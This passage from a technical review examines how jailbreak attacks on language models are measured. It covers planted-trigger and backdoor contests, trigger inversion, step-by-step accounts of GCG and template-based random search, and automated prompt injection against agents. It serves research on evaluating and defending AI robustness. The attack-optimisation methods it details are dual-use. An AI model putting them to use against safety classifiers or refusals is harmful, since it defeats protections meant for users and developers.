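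The increase in robustness doesn't seem to come from greater intelligence. AISI compared the robustness of models in a public attack competition with their scores on a hard science test and found an $R^2$ of 0.097, so the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives attack times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI reports the same kind of gap within a single model, so the longer time must depend on protections that cover some subjects better than others.

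### The model and the product around it

Those protections may be outside the model. Companies often run separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, and AISI credits the recent progress partly to these and partly to better safety training. If an attack makes a model comply half the time and a classifier blocks nine in ten of the harmful answers, the attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time. An unfiltered model that complies 5 per cent of the time would get the same score, and an outside tester couldn't tell the two systems apart.

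Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If Fable is harder to misuse for those tasks, that is because of the added safeguards, not a more capable underlying model.

AISI has seen less progress with open-weight models. Anyone who runs one can switch off the classifiers and test the model alone. But they can also remove the model's refusals by retraining it, so a short attack time doesn't mean that text attacks are easy.

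### What system cards count as evidence

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credits new training techniques with making the model itself "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence consists of offline tests, jailbreak testing inside and outside the company, regression tests against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and new automated attacks. The overview gives no success rates or attack budgets for these tests. A model can pass a regression test simply because developers fixed those particular jailbreaks. The new automated attacks are more informative, but how informative depends on how extensively they searched for jailbreaks.

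Another 2026 system card from Anthropic covers a wider range of tests. It has sections on single harmful requests and longer conversations, and three on prompt injection, which cover external red-teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty. A low success rate on single requests is weak evidence about attacks, because nobody in those tests is searching for a better prompt, as an adaptive attacker or a bounty hunter would.

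Hours of unsuccessful red-teaming also give a rough lower limit on how long a jailbreak takes to find. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that an external bug bounty had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. By the same reasoning as for FAR.AI's 1,000 failed draws, those participants would probably have needed more than about 330 hours per jailbreak on average, far more than AISI's seven. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a typical participant may achieve much less in an hour than an AISI expert, and the bounty tested the classifiers around the model.

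People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak and pointed to its classifiers and red-teaming.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study, tests four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests and a panel of three language models to check each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revise the prompt after each failure. A test using only fixed disguises would have made both models look nearly unbreakable.

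## Whether attacks find solutions known to exist

An attack's success rate is the model's true vulnerability $V$, the fraction of requests that can be broken, multiplied by $q$, the attack's success rate on those requests. Nobody knows $V$ for an aligned model, so $q$ can't be calculated from the success rate. One way round this is to run the attack on problems known to have solutions. $V$ is then 1, so the success rate equals $q$ and measures only how well the attack searches.

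### Planting a solution in an image classifier

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a routine check for image attacks. The paper compares a claim of robustness to a proof of a conjecture, which a critic can reject by finding a mistake in one line, without proving the conjecture false. Similarly, a critic should be able to reject the evidence for a defence without breaking the defence, by showing that the attack used to test it misses adversarial inputs known to exist.

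Their test modifies the defended classifier so that it has such inputs:

1. Take a picture and the bound $\varepsilon$ on how far the attacker may change it. Draw random points well inside the bound and others exactly on it.
2. Run all of these points through every layer of the classifier except the last.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original picture and the inner points in one class and the boundary points in another.
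4. Skip the picture if the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly. If it can, every boundary point is an adversarial input for the new classifier.
5. Run the original attack on the new classifier and record whether it finds any adversarial input.

The new classifier keeps all the earlier layers, so anything in them that hides gradients from the attack is still there. Zimmermann and colleagues also try random points, about as many as the attack made queries. If random points succeed too, the test was easy, and passing it is little evidence that the attack is strong.

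Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks failed it for eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven. They found serious problems in the evaluations of the remaining two and broke both with stronger attacks. A failed test discredits only the evaluation, and the defence itself may still be good. A sound evaluation must pass the test, but passing doesn't guarantee that an evaluation is sound.

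Brute-force search can also provide a known solution. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) does this for image classifiers by sweeping through points near a picture. The method needs a classifier that always gives the same answer for the same input. The paper recommends removing randomness from defences anyway, because it helps attackers who can try repeatedly. If a randomised classifier is right 99 per cent of the time on an attacked picture and an attacker sends that picture 100 times, the probability that the classifier is right every time is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent.

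### The brute-force test on GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues combined the two ideas to test text attacks. If they had chosen a target output first, even brute force might never have found a prompt for it, so they worked backwards:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia as the fixed end of the prompt.
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it, up to a million chosen at random, and record what GPT-2 writes next each time.
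3. Keep the text if GPT-2 nearly always continues it in the same way but occasionally does something else. The rarest continuation becomes the target.
4. Ask the attack to find a sequence that produces this target.

For example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack". But if an opening bracket comes just before the name, the model will probably close the bracket instead. The right prefix can therefore produce an otherwise rare output.

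Carlini and colleagues fixed the rarity at one sequence in a million. They built eight sets of problems, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens under the attacker's control, and averaged the results. They also repeated the test, giving the attacker more tokens than the known solution needed.

| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
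| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA failed to find a solution nearly nine times in ten, although a great many existed. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible sequences of ten tokens. If one in a million works, there are about $10^{41}$ solutions.

The 100 per cent for brute force is true by construction, because a problem entered the test only after brute force had solved it. A fresh search of a million random sequences would do less well. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of working, the search finds at least one solution with probability

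$$1-\left(1-10^{-6}\right)^{10^6} \approx 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63$$

Random guessing would therefore solve about 63 per cent of the problems, nearly six times as many as ARCA. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because some of the targets may be rarer than they looked. An output with a true frequency of one in ten million has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million tries, and if it appears once, its estimated frequency is one in a million. A million tries is about four times as many as a standard GCG run makes. If ARCA tested far fewer sequences than that, part of its failure came from too little compute rather than a poor choice of what to test.

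Carlini and colleagues consider GPT-2 easier to attack than an aligned model, and conclude that attacks that fail on it are unlikely to do better on harder models. But the difficulty also depends on the output the attacker wants. In Carlini and colleagues' chat experiment, ARCA made the same GPT-2 produce toxic phrases in up to 84 per cent of cases, so those phrases must have been much easier to elicit than outputs chosen for their rarity. They add that controlling the output from a distance, with fixed text between the attack and the output, is much harder than what the attacks were designed to do.

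### What a pass rate says about a failed attack

ARCA broke 8 per cent of the test cases on Vicuna with its tokens placed after the question, and it finds 11.1 per cent of known solutions. The share of Vicuna cases that were breakable cannot be estimated by dividing the first figure by the second, which would give 72 per cent, because the same division for GPT-2 gives 84 / 11.1, or 757 per cent.

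The division isn't valid because $q$ depends on the model and the target as well as on the attack. Carlini and colleagues measured $q$ for rare, harmless outputs of GPT-2, and it could be higher or lower for toxic phrases from Vicuna. The 8 per cent therefore remains a lower bound.

A pass rate is more useful for judging how much a failure should change one's mind. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a given request can or can't be broken, and an attack then fails on it. If the attack finds existing solutions 11.1 per cent of the time, the chance that the request is breakable falls only from 50 per cent to

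$$\frac{0.5\times 0.889}{0.5\times 0.889+0.5} \approx 0.47$$

If an attack that finds 99 per cent of existing solutions failed in the same way, the probability that a solution exists would fall to 1 per cent. This calculation also assumes that the pass rate on the test problems applies to the request, but even a rough version shows how little one can learn from ARCA's failures.

### A thousand planted triggers

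Later in 2023, the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, tested text attacks on a much larger set of known solutions. The organisers trained open Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, to answer 1,000 secret triggers with fixed malicious outputs, called payloads. There were 100 payloads, each with ten triggers. Contestants received the models' weights from before and after this training, all 100 payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find triggers for the other 80.

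Maloyan and colleagues describe two scores, both running from 0 to 1. The forcing score measures how closely the model's output matches the payload when the model receives a submitted trigger. Recall measures how closely the submitted triggers match the planted ones. Both use BLEU, a measure of how many runs of words two texts share, so a forcing score of 0.05 does not necessarily mean that the model produced 5 per cent of the payloads exactly.

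| Method | Forcing the payload | Recall of planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers (Wallace and colleagues) | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, default settings | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

Every payload had at least ten working triggers, so the low forcing scores must come from weak attacks. Someone who had run only GCG with its default settings could have concluded that the payloads were almost impossible to elicit, but the other GCG row shows that a better version of the same attack elicited nearly all of them. To make the task harder, the organisers had trained the models to resist standard attacks such as PEZ and GCG. This evidently made the triggers harder for the default attacks to find without removing them. Maloyan and colleagues report that most participants came close to a perfect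 forcing score, and that even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could do so.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, explain how they won the contest on the smaller model. The main change was to the loss. The usual token-forcing loss adds up the losses of all the target tokens, but a model that always picks its most probable token goes wrong as soon as one target token falls behind a rival. Straznickas and colleagues therefore concentrated on the worst token. With $\ell_i$ as the loss on the $i$-th of $n$ target tokens, they minimised a smooth version of the maximum called mellowmax:

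$$\mathrm{mm}_\omega(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n) = \frac{1}{\omega}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega \ell_i}\right)$$

Suppose the payload has four tokens. The model gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.22 under prompt A, and 0.61 each under prompt B. The summed loss is 1.67 for A and 1.98 for B, so the usual attack selects A, although the model may well produce a different last token. B is certain to work, because every target token has more than half the probability. With $\omega = 5$, mellowmax is 1.24 for A and 0.49 for B, so the attack correctly selects B.

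Straznickas and colleagues also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force an output on one GPU from 120 seconds to 17. They say published comparisons often make GCG look weaker than it is by running it with poor settings or counting computation unfairly.

A third improvement depended on the contest itself. When they searched for a trigger for one payload, starting from a known trigger for an unrelated payload meant the search needed far fewer steps, sometimes only one to three. This surprised them, and they suspect that the training had somehow connected the triggers inside the model. An attacker has no such starting points on an ordinary aligned model, so the score of 0.987 probably overstates how well the same attack would do there.

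### Why nobody recovered the planted triggers

Recall hardly improved. Random sentences from a distribution like that of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because short texts share some words by chance. The winners scored 0.167, and no team exceeded 0.17.

This apparent failure to find known solutions has a different cause. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the planted triggers and found that only about a third were local optima in the final models, meaning that GCG found no better trigger nearby, compared with 5.5 per cent in the models from the contest's development phase. Running GCG for fifty steps from a planted trigger reduced the loss by about 30 per cent in the final models and 70 per cent in the earlier ones. An attack that minimises this loss will usually leave the planted trigger even if it starts there, because other triggers force the payload better.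 They also tried several other losses, but none singled out the planted triggers.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations*, concludes that existing methods can't reliably audit a model for planted triggers and that developers should focus on controlling their training data. Maloyan also suggests that the gap between forcing and recall grows with model size, but this is still a guess because the trigger experiments used only the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

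Straznickas and colleagues cite work in cryptography suggesting that someone could plant triggers that no efficient search would find. Researchers have shown this only for toy models, but it limits what we can fairly expect of an attack in a known-solution test. If a trigger is a random password and nothing in the loss leads an attacker towards it, missing it is not a defect in the attack. Carlini and colleagues' test is fairer in this respect, because a million random guesses have a good chance of solving each problem.

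### Five chatbots with a secret suffix

In the Trojan Detection Challenge, each trigger had to produce one exact text. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest closer to a jailbreak, held at that year's SaTML conference. They trained five copies of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, but tampered with a quarter of the training data so that each copy would comply whenever a secret suffix followed the request. Contestants looked for one suffix per model, of 5 to 15 tokens, that would make the answers to all requests as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the harmlessness of the answers, so lower scores were better for the contestants. Each total below is the sum of the average scores on the five models.

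| Suffixes | Total score | Share of the planted effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | +12.0 | 0% |
| Planted | −37.7 | 100% |
| First team (TML) | −33.4 | 91% |
| Second team (Krystof Mitka) | −29.7 | 84% |
| Third team (Cod) | −20.4 | 65% |

The two leading teams combined text search with a comparison of the models' token embeddings. They reasoned that training on a secret suffix would change the embeddings of its tokens more than those of other tokens, and the five models could be compared because they had all started from the same base model. TML compared each model with each of the other four, listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most in each comparison, and kept only the tokens that appeared in all four lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates, there are about $9\times10^{8}$ possible five-token suffixes, few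 enough for a simple random search to be practical, compared with $3\times10^{22}$ for the whole vocabulary.

Mitka also compared embeddings, then guessed missing pieces of words using the organisers' hint that some suffixes were readable English. This recovered one planted suffix exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody is likely to have several models with the same origin and different planted triggers.

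On the fifth model, the planted suffix almost completely removed refusals, scoring −7.5. The two leading teams reached −6.7 and −7.3, but none of the other ten got below −1.3. Cod, which used a genetic search with GCG steps, came within about 2.1 points of the planted suffix on the second, third and fourth models but scored +0.3 on the fifth.

Rando and colleagues say that only one submitted suffix beat the planted one, although their leaderboard shows two, both on the fourth model. They infer that planted triggers are close to an upper limit on a model's harmful behaviour. But most of the contestants' searches were too weak to support this, since they couldn't even match the suffixes known to exist. TML's result on the fourth model is also evidence against it. That model often gave nearly the same refusal to different requests, so the team used gradients to find a suffix that made this refusal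 less likely. The suffix scored −7.1, against −5.2 for the planted one, and shared no tokens with it.

### Recovering an exact input

A planted trigger is hard to identify when many other inputs produce the same output. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by giving a small language model a hidden input and having search programs try to reconstruct it from the output. The programs received either 25 tokens of output text or the model's logits for one output token. Logits are the raw scores the model assigns to every token in its vocabulary, and different inputs should give different scores.

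Their own program, SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam), runs gradient descent on mixtures of tokens, like GBDA. At every step, it also shrinks the weights of the mixtures towards zero and checks whether the heaviest tokens already solve the problem. It clears the optimiser's memory every 50 steps and starts again from a random point every 1,500. Without the shrinking, SODA's success rate fell from 79.5 to 20.0 per cent.

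The table gives the share of random inputs, between one and ten tokens long, that some of the programs recovered exactly.

| Program | From logits | From text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

When SODA found an input with matching logits, it was always the original input, so the logits column properly tests whether an attack finds a known solution. GCG failed this test 88 per cent of the time with roughly 490,000 trials per input, a budget Skapars and colleagues chose to make its running time similar to SODA's. SODA also missed known solutions on a model with 3 billion parameters, where it recovered every one-token input, 42 per cent of five-token inputs and none with nine or ten tokens.

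The text column is much harder to interpret, because a program can find an input that produces the target text without recovering the original input. Skapars and colleagues tested for this on inputs of up to three tokens. When SODA had to match a single output token, 98 per cent of the matching inputs were not the original. This fell to 15 per cent with 25 output tokens and to zero with 50. Contestants in the Trojan Detection Challenge had only the text of each payload, so even an excellent search could have returned mostly wrong triggers.

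SODA recovered six triggers from the challenge exactly, each in fewer than 1,000 steps. But it attacked a model from the development phase and had the logits that the planted triggers produce. The contestants didn't have those logits, which can only be obtained by running the model on the trigger or from a record of someone else doing so.

SODA finds about 90 per cent of four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, so when it fails, Skapars and colleagues conclude with 90 per cent confidence that any input that produced the output was not four tokens long. That confidence is about right if, before the search, there was a 50 per cent chance that the input was four tokens long. If that chance was 90 per cent, the failure lowers it only to 47 per cent.

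### Telling the planted trigger from the others

Trigger inversion tries to work out a planted trigger from the model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* that none of the earlier methods they review had been shown to find the true trigger. They worked on a small model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and planted in it a neutral three-word phrase that always led to "positive". A search for words that push the answer towards "positive" mostly returns words of praise, which have that effect without any planted trigger.

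The solution is to penalise words that work for ordinary reasons. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, an improved version of the method, score each candidate $z$ by

$$J(z) = M(z) + \lambda\, C(z)$$

where lower is better. $M$ is low when the candidate makes the model confident in the target answer. $C$ is high when the candidate moves the model's internal vectors in the direction of genuinely positive reviews. The word "effective" had the best $M$ of any token, 0.241, but its $C$ was 0.327, so with $\lambda = 50$ its total was 16.6. One word of the planted phrase had a worse $M$ of 0.798 but a $C$ of only 0.100, for a total of 5.8. It ranked 830th on $M$ alone and second on $J$. The method then builds longer phrases by adding tokens to the best short ones.

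The approach also works on larger models. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), it recovered a three-token trigger in 24 to 30 of 30 runs on models with up to 12 billion parameters, while the comparison method recovered it in 7 to 19. Both found a one-token trigger every time. These triggers are short, and a search that builds a phrase one token at a time would work much less well on a long trigger whose words have no effect separately. Still, the results suggest that the contestants of 2023 lacked a way to recognise the planted triggers at least as much as they lacked a good search. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the backdoored model to propose its own trigger.

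Investigators need the exact trigger to learn what an attacker planted, but a developer who only wants to remove the backdoor may not. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model to write substitute triggers, then retrains the backdoored model to answer correctly when they are present. An attacker who only wants the payload doesn't need a particular trigger either. Forcing is therefore the relevant score for judging attacks on aligned models, and low recall is not evidence of a weak search.

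### From planted outputs to aligned models

Straznickas and colleagues also entered the challenge's other track, in which contestants had to make the safety-trained Llama 2 carry out 50 kinds of harmful request. They again used GCG, with the improved loss, and came fourth on the smaller model. They often got the reply to open with an enthusiastic promise to help, but Llama 2 would then write that it was joking and refuse. Sometimes it stopped after apparently beginning the task.

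Forcing a planted payload is the attack's whole aim, but forcing an aligned model's opening words is only a proxy for getting a harmful answer. An attack can therefore pass every forcing test and still fail on Llama 2, either because its objective is wrong or because no working input exists. The planted triggers may also be easier to find than natural ones. Straznickas and colleagues think many of the unintended triggers were a side effect of the training that inserted the planted ones. There is no reason to expect safety training to have side effects that help attacks in this way.

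## Whether better search keeps raising success on the same models

Open weights don't change once people have downloaded them. If a new attack breaks requests that an older attack couldn't break on the same model, those requests were breakable all along and the older attack missed them. Nobody needs to plant a trigger or know the model's true vulnerability $V$ to draw this conclusion, because $V$ is the same for both attacks. For attacks $A$ and $B$ on one model,

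$$\mathrm{ASR}(B)-\mathrm{ASR}(A) = V\,(q_B-q_A)$$

and this difference is the least that $A$ can have missed.

The argument only works if both attacks choose from the same inputs. An attack that can rewrite the whole prompt has more options than one that adds 20 tokens to the end. Adding inputs to the allowed set $S$ can raise $V(S)$, the share of requests that at least one input in $S$ breaks, and can never lower it. Success may then rise because there are more working inputs to find. The model would still be weaker than it looked, but the rise wouldn't show that the older attack searched badly. Both attacks must also be tested on the same requests and scored by the same judge. Published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 range from 4 per cent to more than 80 per cent, depending on the task and the judge, so comparisons within one paper are much safer than comparisons between papers.

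### How GCG works

Zou and colleagues published GCG in July 2023, about a month after Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed. With their settings, it works like this:

1. Add 20 filler tokens to the end of the request.
2. Estimate the effect of every possible swap at each of the 20 positions, as HotFlip does.
3. Shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates at each position. This gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
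4. Draw 512 of these swaps at random. Each changes a single token.
5. Run the model on all 512 resulting suffixes, compute their exact losses and adopt the suffix with the lowest.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 500 steps in all.

The attack adopts the best of the 512 candidate suffixes even if it is worse than the current one, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

None of GCG's parts was new. Zou and colleagues call it a simple extension of AutoPrompt, which picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there, whereas GCG samples swaps across all positions. Suppose only 2 of 20 positions have helpful swaps, with 25 on each position's shortlist. If AutoPrompt picks positions at random, it picks one of those two in one step out of ten. GCG draws about five of the 50 helpful swaps per step, and the chance that it draws none is less than 1 per cent.

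Zou and colleagues compared four attacks on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2. In one test, the attack tokens made up the whole user message and had to make the model produce an exact harmful text, 16 tokens long on average. In a second, the tokens followed a harmful request and had to make the model attempt it. They also optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. The table gives success rates in per cent.

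| Attack | Vicuna, exact text | Vicuna, request | Llama 2, exact text | Llama 2, request | Llama 2, one suffix for new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 3 | 45 | 35 |
| GCG | 88 | 99 | 57 | 56 | 84 |

AutoPrompt and GCG used the same loss, suffix length, shortlist size and number of trials, and differed only in how they chose which positions to change. Because of this difference, AutoPrompt missed at least 63 of the 100 exact texts on Vicuna and at least 54 on Llama 2. Testing on an easy target can hide how poor a search is. The two attacks did almost equally well on Vicuna's harmful requests, probably because the requests were so easy to break that even the weaker attack succeeded.

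GCG itself also missed working suffixes. On Llama 2, it succeeded on 56 per cent of requests when it optimised a separate suffix for each, but a single suffix optimised on many requests together worked on 84 per cent of other requests. The two sets contain different requests, but if they are about equally hard, GCG's separate runs missed a working suffix for at least a quarter of them. Averaging the gradient over many requests may have reduced the gradient's errors, much as ARCA's averaging does.

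### GCG's descendants

Many later attacks modify GCG, and *TAO-Attack* compares several of them on the same three models. On Vicuna and Mistral, GCG already succeeds on more than 90 per cent of requests, so the later attacks can raise the success rate by much only on Llama 2.

| Attack | Main change from GCG | Success on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 54% |
| MAC | Averages the gradient over past steps | 56% |
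| Probe sampling | Screens candidates with a smaller model | 56% |
| Jia and colleagues' method | New target texts, several swaps at once, better starting suffixes | 100% |
| TAO-Attack | New losses and a new way to rank swaps | 100% |

The two attacks that changed only the search gained two percentage points, which could be chance. The two that reached 100 per cent also changed the objective, so the table doesn't show how much of their gain came from better search.

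The new ranking in *TAO-Attack* addresses the fault in the earlier toy example, where GCG's estimate ranked the distant token B above the nearby token A. The method first keeps only the candidate steps closest in direction to steepest descent, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Among those, it favours larger steps. In the toy example, the cosine is 1 for the step to A and 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6 for the step to B, so A now comes first. Xu and colleagues report that this ranking alone raised success and reduced the number of iterations.

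### Random search from a hand-written template

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, did without gradients altogether. Their attack needs only the probabilities that the model gives to the first token of its reply:

1. Put the request into a hand-written template that sets rules for the answer, and add a suffix of 25 tokens.
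2. Replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix.
3. Keep the change if it makes a chosen first token of the reply more probable. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat up to 10,000 times, with up to ten restarts.
5. When a suffix works on an easy request, use it as the starting point for harder ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues call this self-transfer.

They tested the attack on 50 harmful requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, as judge, scored the answer ten out of ten. The attack succeeded on every request against three sizes of Llama 2, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Gemma, Vicuna, Mistral and GPT-4o, among others. It also succeeded on every request against R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG.

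The next table separates the template from the search. A dash marks a combination without a reported figure.

| Model | Template only | Plus random search | Plus self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
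| GPT-4o, rewritten template | 72% | – | 100% |
| R2D2, usual template | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, template with an example | 90% | 100% | – |

The first row is some of the best evidence that the earlier failures came from the search. Success rose from 50 to 100 per cent with the same model, template, loss and judge. Only the starting suffix changed, although finding it took some extra computing. Half of the requests had working suffixes that the same random search had missed from its usual starting point.

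The template alone never succeeded on Llama 2, but the table doesn't include random search without it, so the template may still have been essential. The GPT-4o results suggest that it was. The usual template failed on every request to that model, and adding random search barely helped. After Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote the template for GPT-4o, it succeeded 72 per cent of the time before any search. Random search seems to work well only when the template has already brought the model close to complying.

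On R2D2, most of the gain came from allowing a wider range of inputs. The model had learned to refuse a request followed by a suffix, and random search for a suffix succeeded on only 12 per cent of requests, even with self-transfer. Andriushchenko and colleagues then used a template containing an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate, which succeeded on 90 per cent of requests without any search. Mazeika and colleagues' low success rate for GCG may therefore have been roughly right for suffix attacks but a poor guide to text attacks in general.

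Random search also shows a warning sign that the image researchers described. On Gemma, with 1,000 steps per attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues got the best results with suffixes of about 25 tokens. Longer suffixes gave a worse loss on average, even though more tokens should give the attacker more ways to succeed. They attribute this to the difficulty of the search. Very long suffixes also tended to make the model answer an unrelated question, so success could fall even when the loss was low.

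The search needed little computing once a good starting suffix was available. On the models Andriushchenko and colleagues plotted, most requests then took fewer than 200 steps, or about a minute on one GPU for Llama 3. A standard GCG run makes 256,000 trials. This comparison leaves out the work of writing the templates, and the team tuned the rules in theirs one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### What the gradient contributes

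On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, random search without self-transfer succeeded on 50 per cent of requests and GCG on 54 per cent, according to the same kind of judge. Only the random search used a template, which may have made up for its lack of gradient information, so the similar rates don't show that the gradient hardly matters.

*Claudini*, whose latest version dates from November 2026, compares gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues removed the templates, starting suffixes and other jailbreak-specific parts from 33 published attacks. They then gave each attack the same amount of computing to make a model produce random tokens, and recorded the loss per target token, averaged over five models. GCG, which uses gradients, had a loss of 4.43. The stripped version of Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search had a loss of 12.33, and two other gradient-free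 attacks did even worse.

Gradients evidently help a great deal when the target is a string of unrelated tokens. They may help less in a jailbreak, where the attacker only needs to change the first word of the reply from refusal to agreement and can check each random swap directly. *Claudini* warns that an attack that ranks low in its test isn't necessarily weak at the task it was built for.

Neither comparison isolates the gradient's effect. A test could run GCG twice and change only how it shortlists the 256 tokens at each position, using the gradient in one run and random choice in the other. The gradient doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth using, because it adds less than 1 per cent to the computation in each step.

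In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) argue that the gradient is too noisy a guide for difficult targets or well-defended models. They instead shortlist tokens with a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The attack starts with a prompt made entirely of blanks. At each step, the diffusion model proposes likely tokens for some positions and fills any remaining blanks. The attacker then measures the loss of each completed draft on the target model and keeps the best one. The attack needs output probabilities but no gradients, and its prompts are readable because the proposals come from a model of ordinary language. Turbal and colleagues report a higher success rate than those of the attacks they compared it with. However, they also add terms to the loss for fluency and for getting past a safety filter,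 so this result doesn't settle how useful the gradient is either.

GCG has also done poorly against AI agents. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used it to plant instructions in e-mails and other data that an agent reads. On Qwen3-4B, GCG hijacked the agent in 24.1 per cent of attempts. TAP, in which a language model rewrites the planted text, succeeded in 45.2 per cent without access to the weights. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's optimisation being unstable at a reasonable computing budget. But TAP also produces very different inputs from GCG, so better search explains at most part of the gap.

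### Where the attack tokens go

Almost all of these attacks put their tokens after the request, mainly by convention. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) ran GCG on 100 harmful requests with the tokens either before or after the request, then tried each finished set in both places.

| Model | Optimised before the request, tried there | Tried in both places | Optimised after the request, tried there | Tried in both places |
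|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Neither prefixes nor suffixes always work better. Testing only suffixes would make Qwen2.5 look noticeably more robust, and testing only prefixes would do the same for Mistral. On Vicuna, copying a finished prefix to the end of the request raised attack success from 83 to 99 per cent without further optimisation.

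The "both places" columns count two tries, so a second try in the original position might have produced some of the same gain. An extra try is less likely to explain the largest gain, which Eddoubi and colleagues found when they used suffixes optimised on Llama 2 to attack Vicuna. These suffixes worked on 24 per cent of requests when placed after the request, and on 73 per cent when they could go in either place.

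Attackers can also put tokens on both sides of the planted instruction, which worked best for GCG in preliminary runs by Hofer and colleagues. All these options enlarge the set of allowed inputs, so a higher success rate from using them is weaker evidence of poor search than the texts AutoPrompt missed or the effect of self-transfer.

### Attack programs written by AI agents

After comparing the 33 existing attacks, Panfilov and colleagues tested how much attacks could improve while the models stayed the same. They gave AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code the code of the existing attacks and a program that measured the loss each attack reached within a fixed computing budget. Each agent wrote a new attack, ran it, checked the loss and tried again, sometimes for more than a hundred versions. The table compares some old and new attacks on random targets that the agents had not used during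 development. The loss is again an average per target token over five models, and tuning means 100 automatic trials of different settings.

| Attack | Year | Loss with default settings | Loss after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 2023 | 11.21 | – |
| GBDA | 2021 | 11.01 | – |
| AutoPrompt | 2020 | 9.24 | – |
| ARCA | 2023 | 7.11 | – |
| Geisler and colleagues' gradient descent | 2024 | 4.44 | – |
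| GCG | 2023 | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| Best older attack after tuning (a GCG variant) | 2024 | 3.43 | 2.51 |
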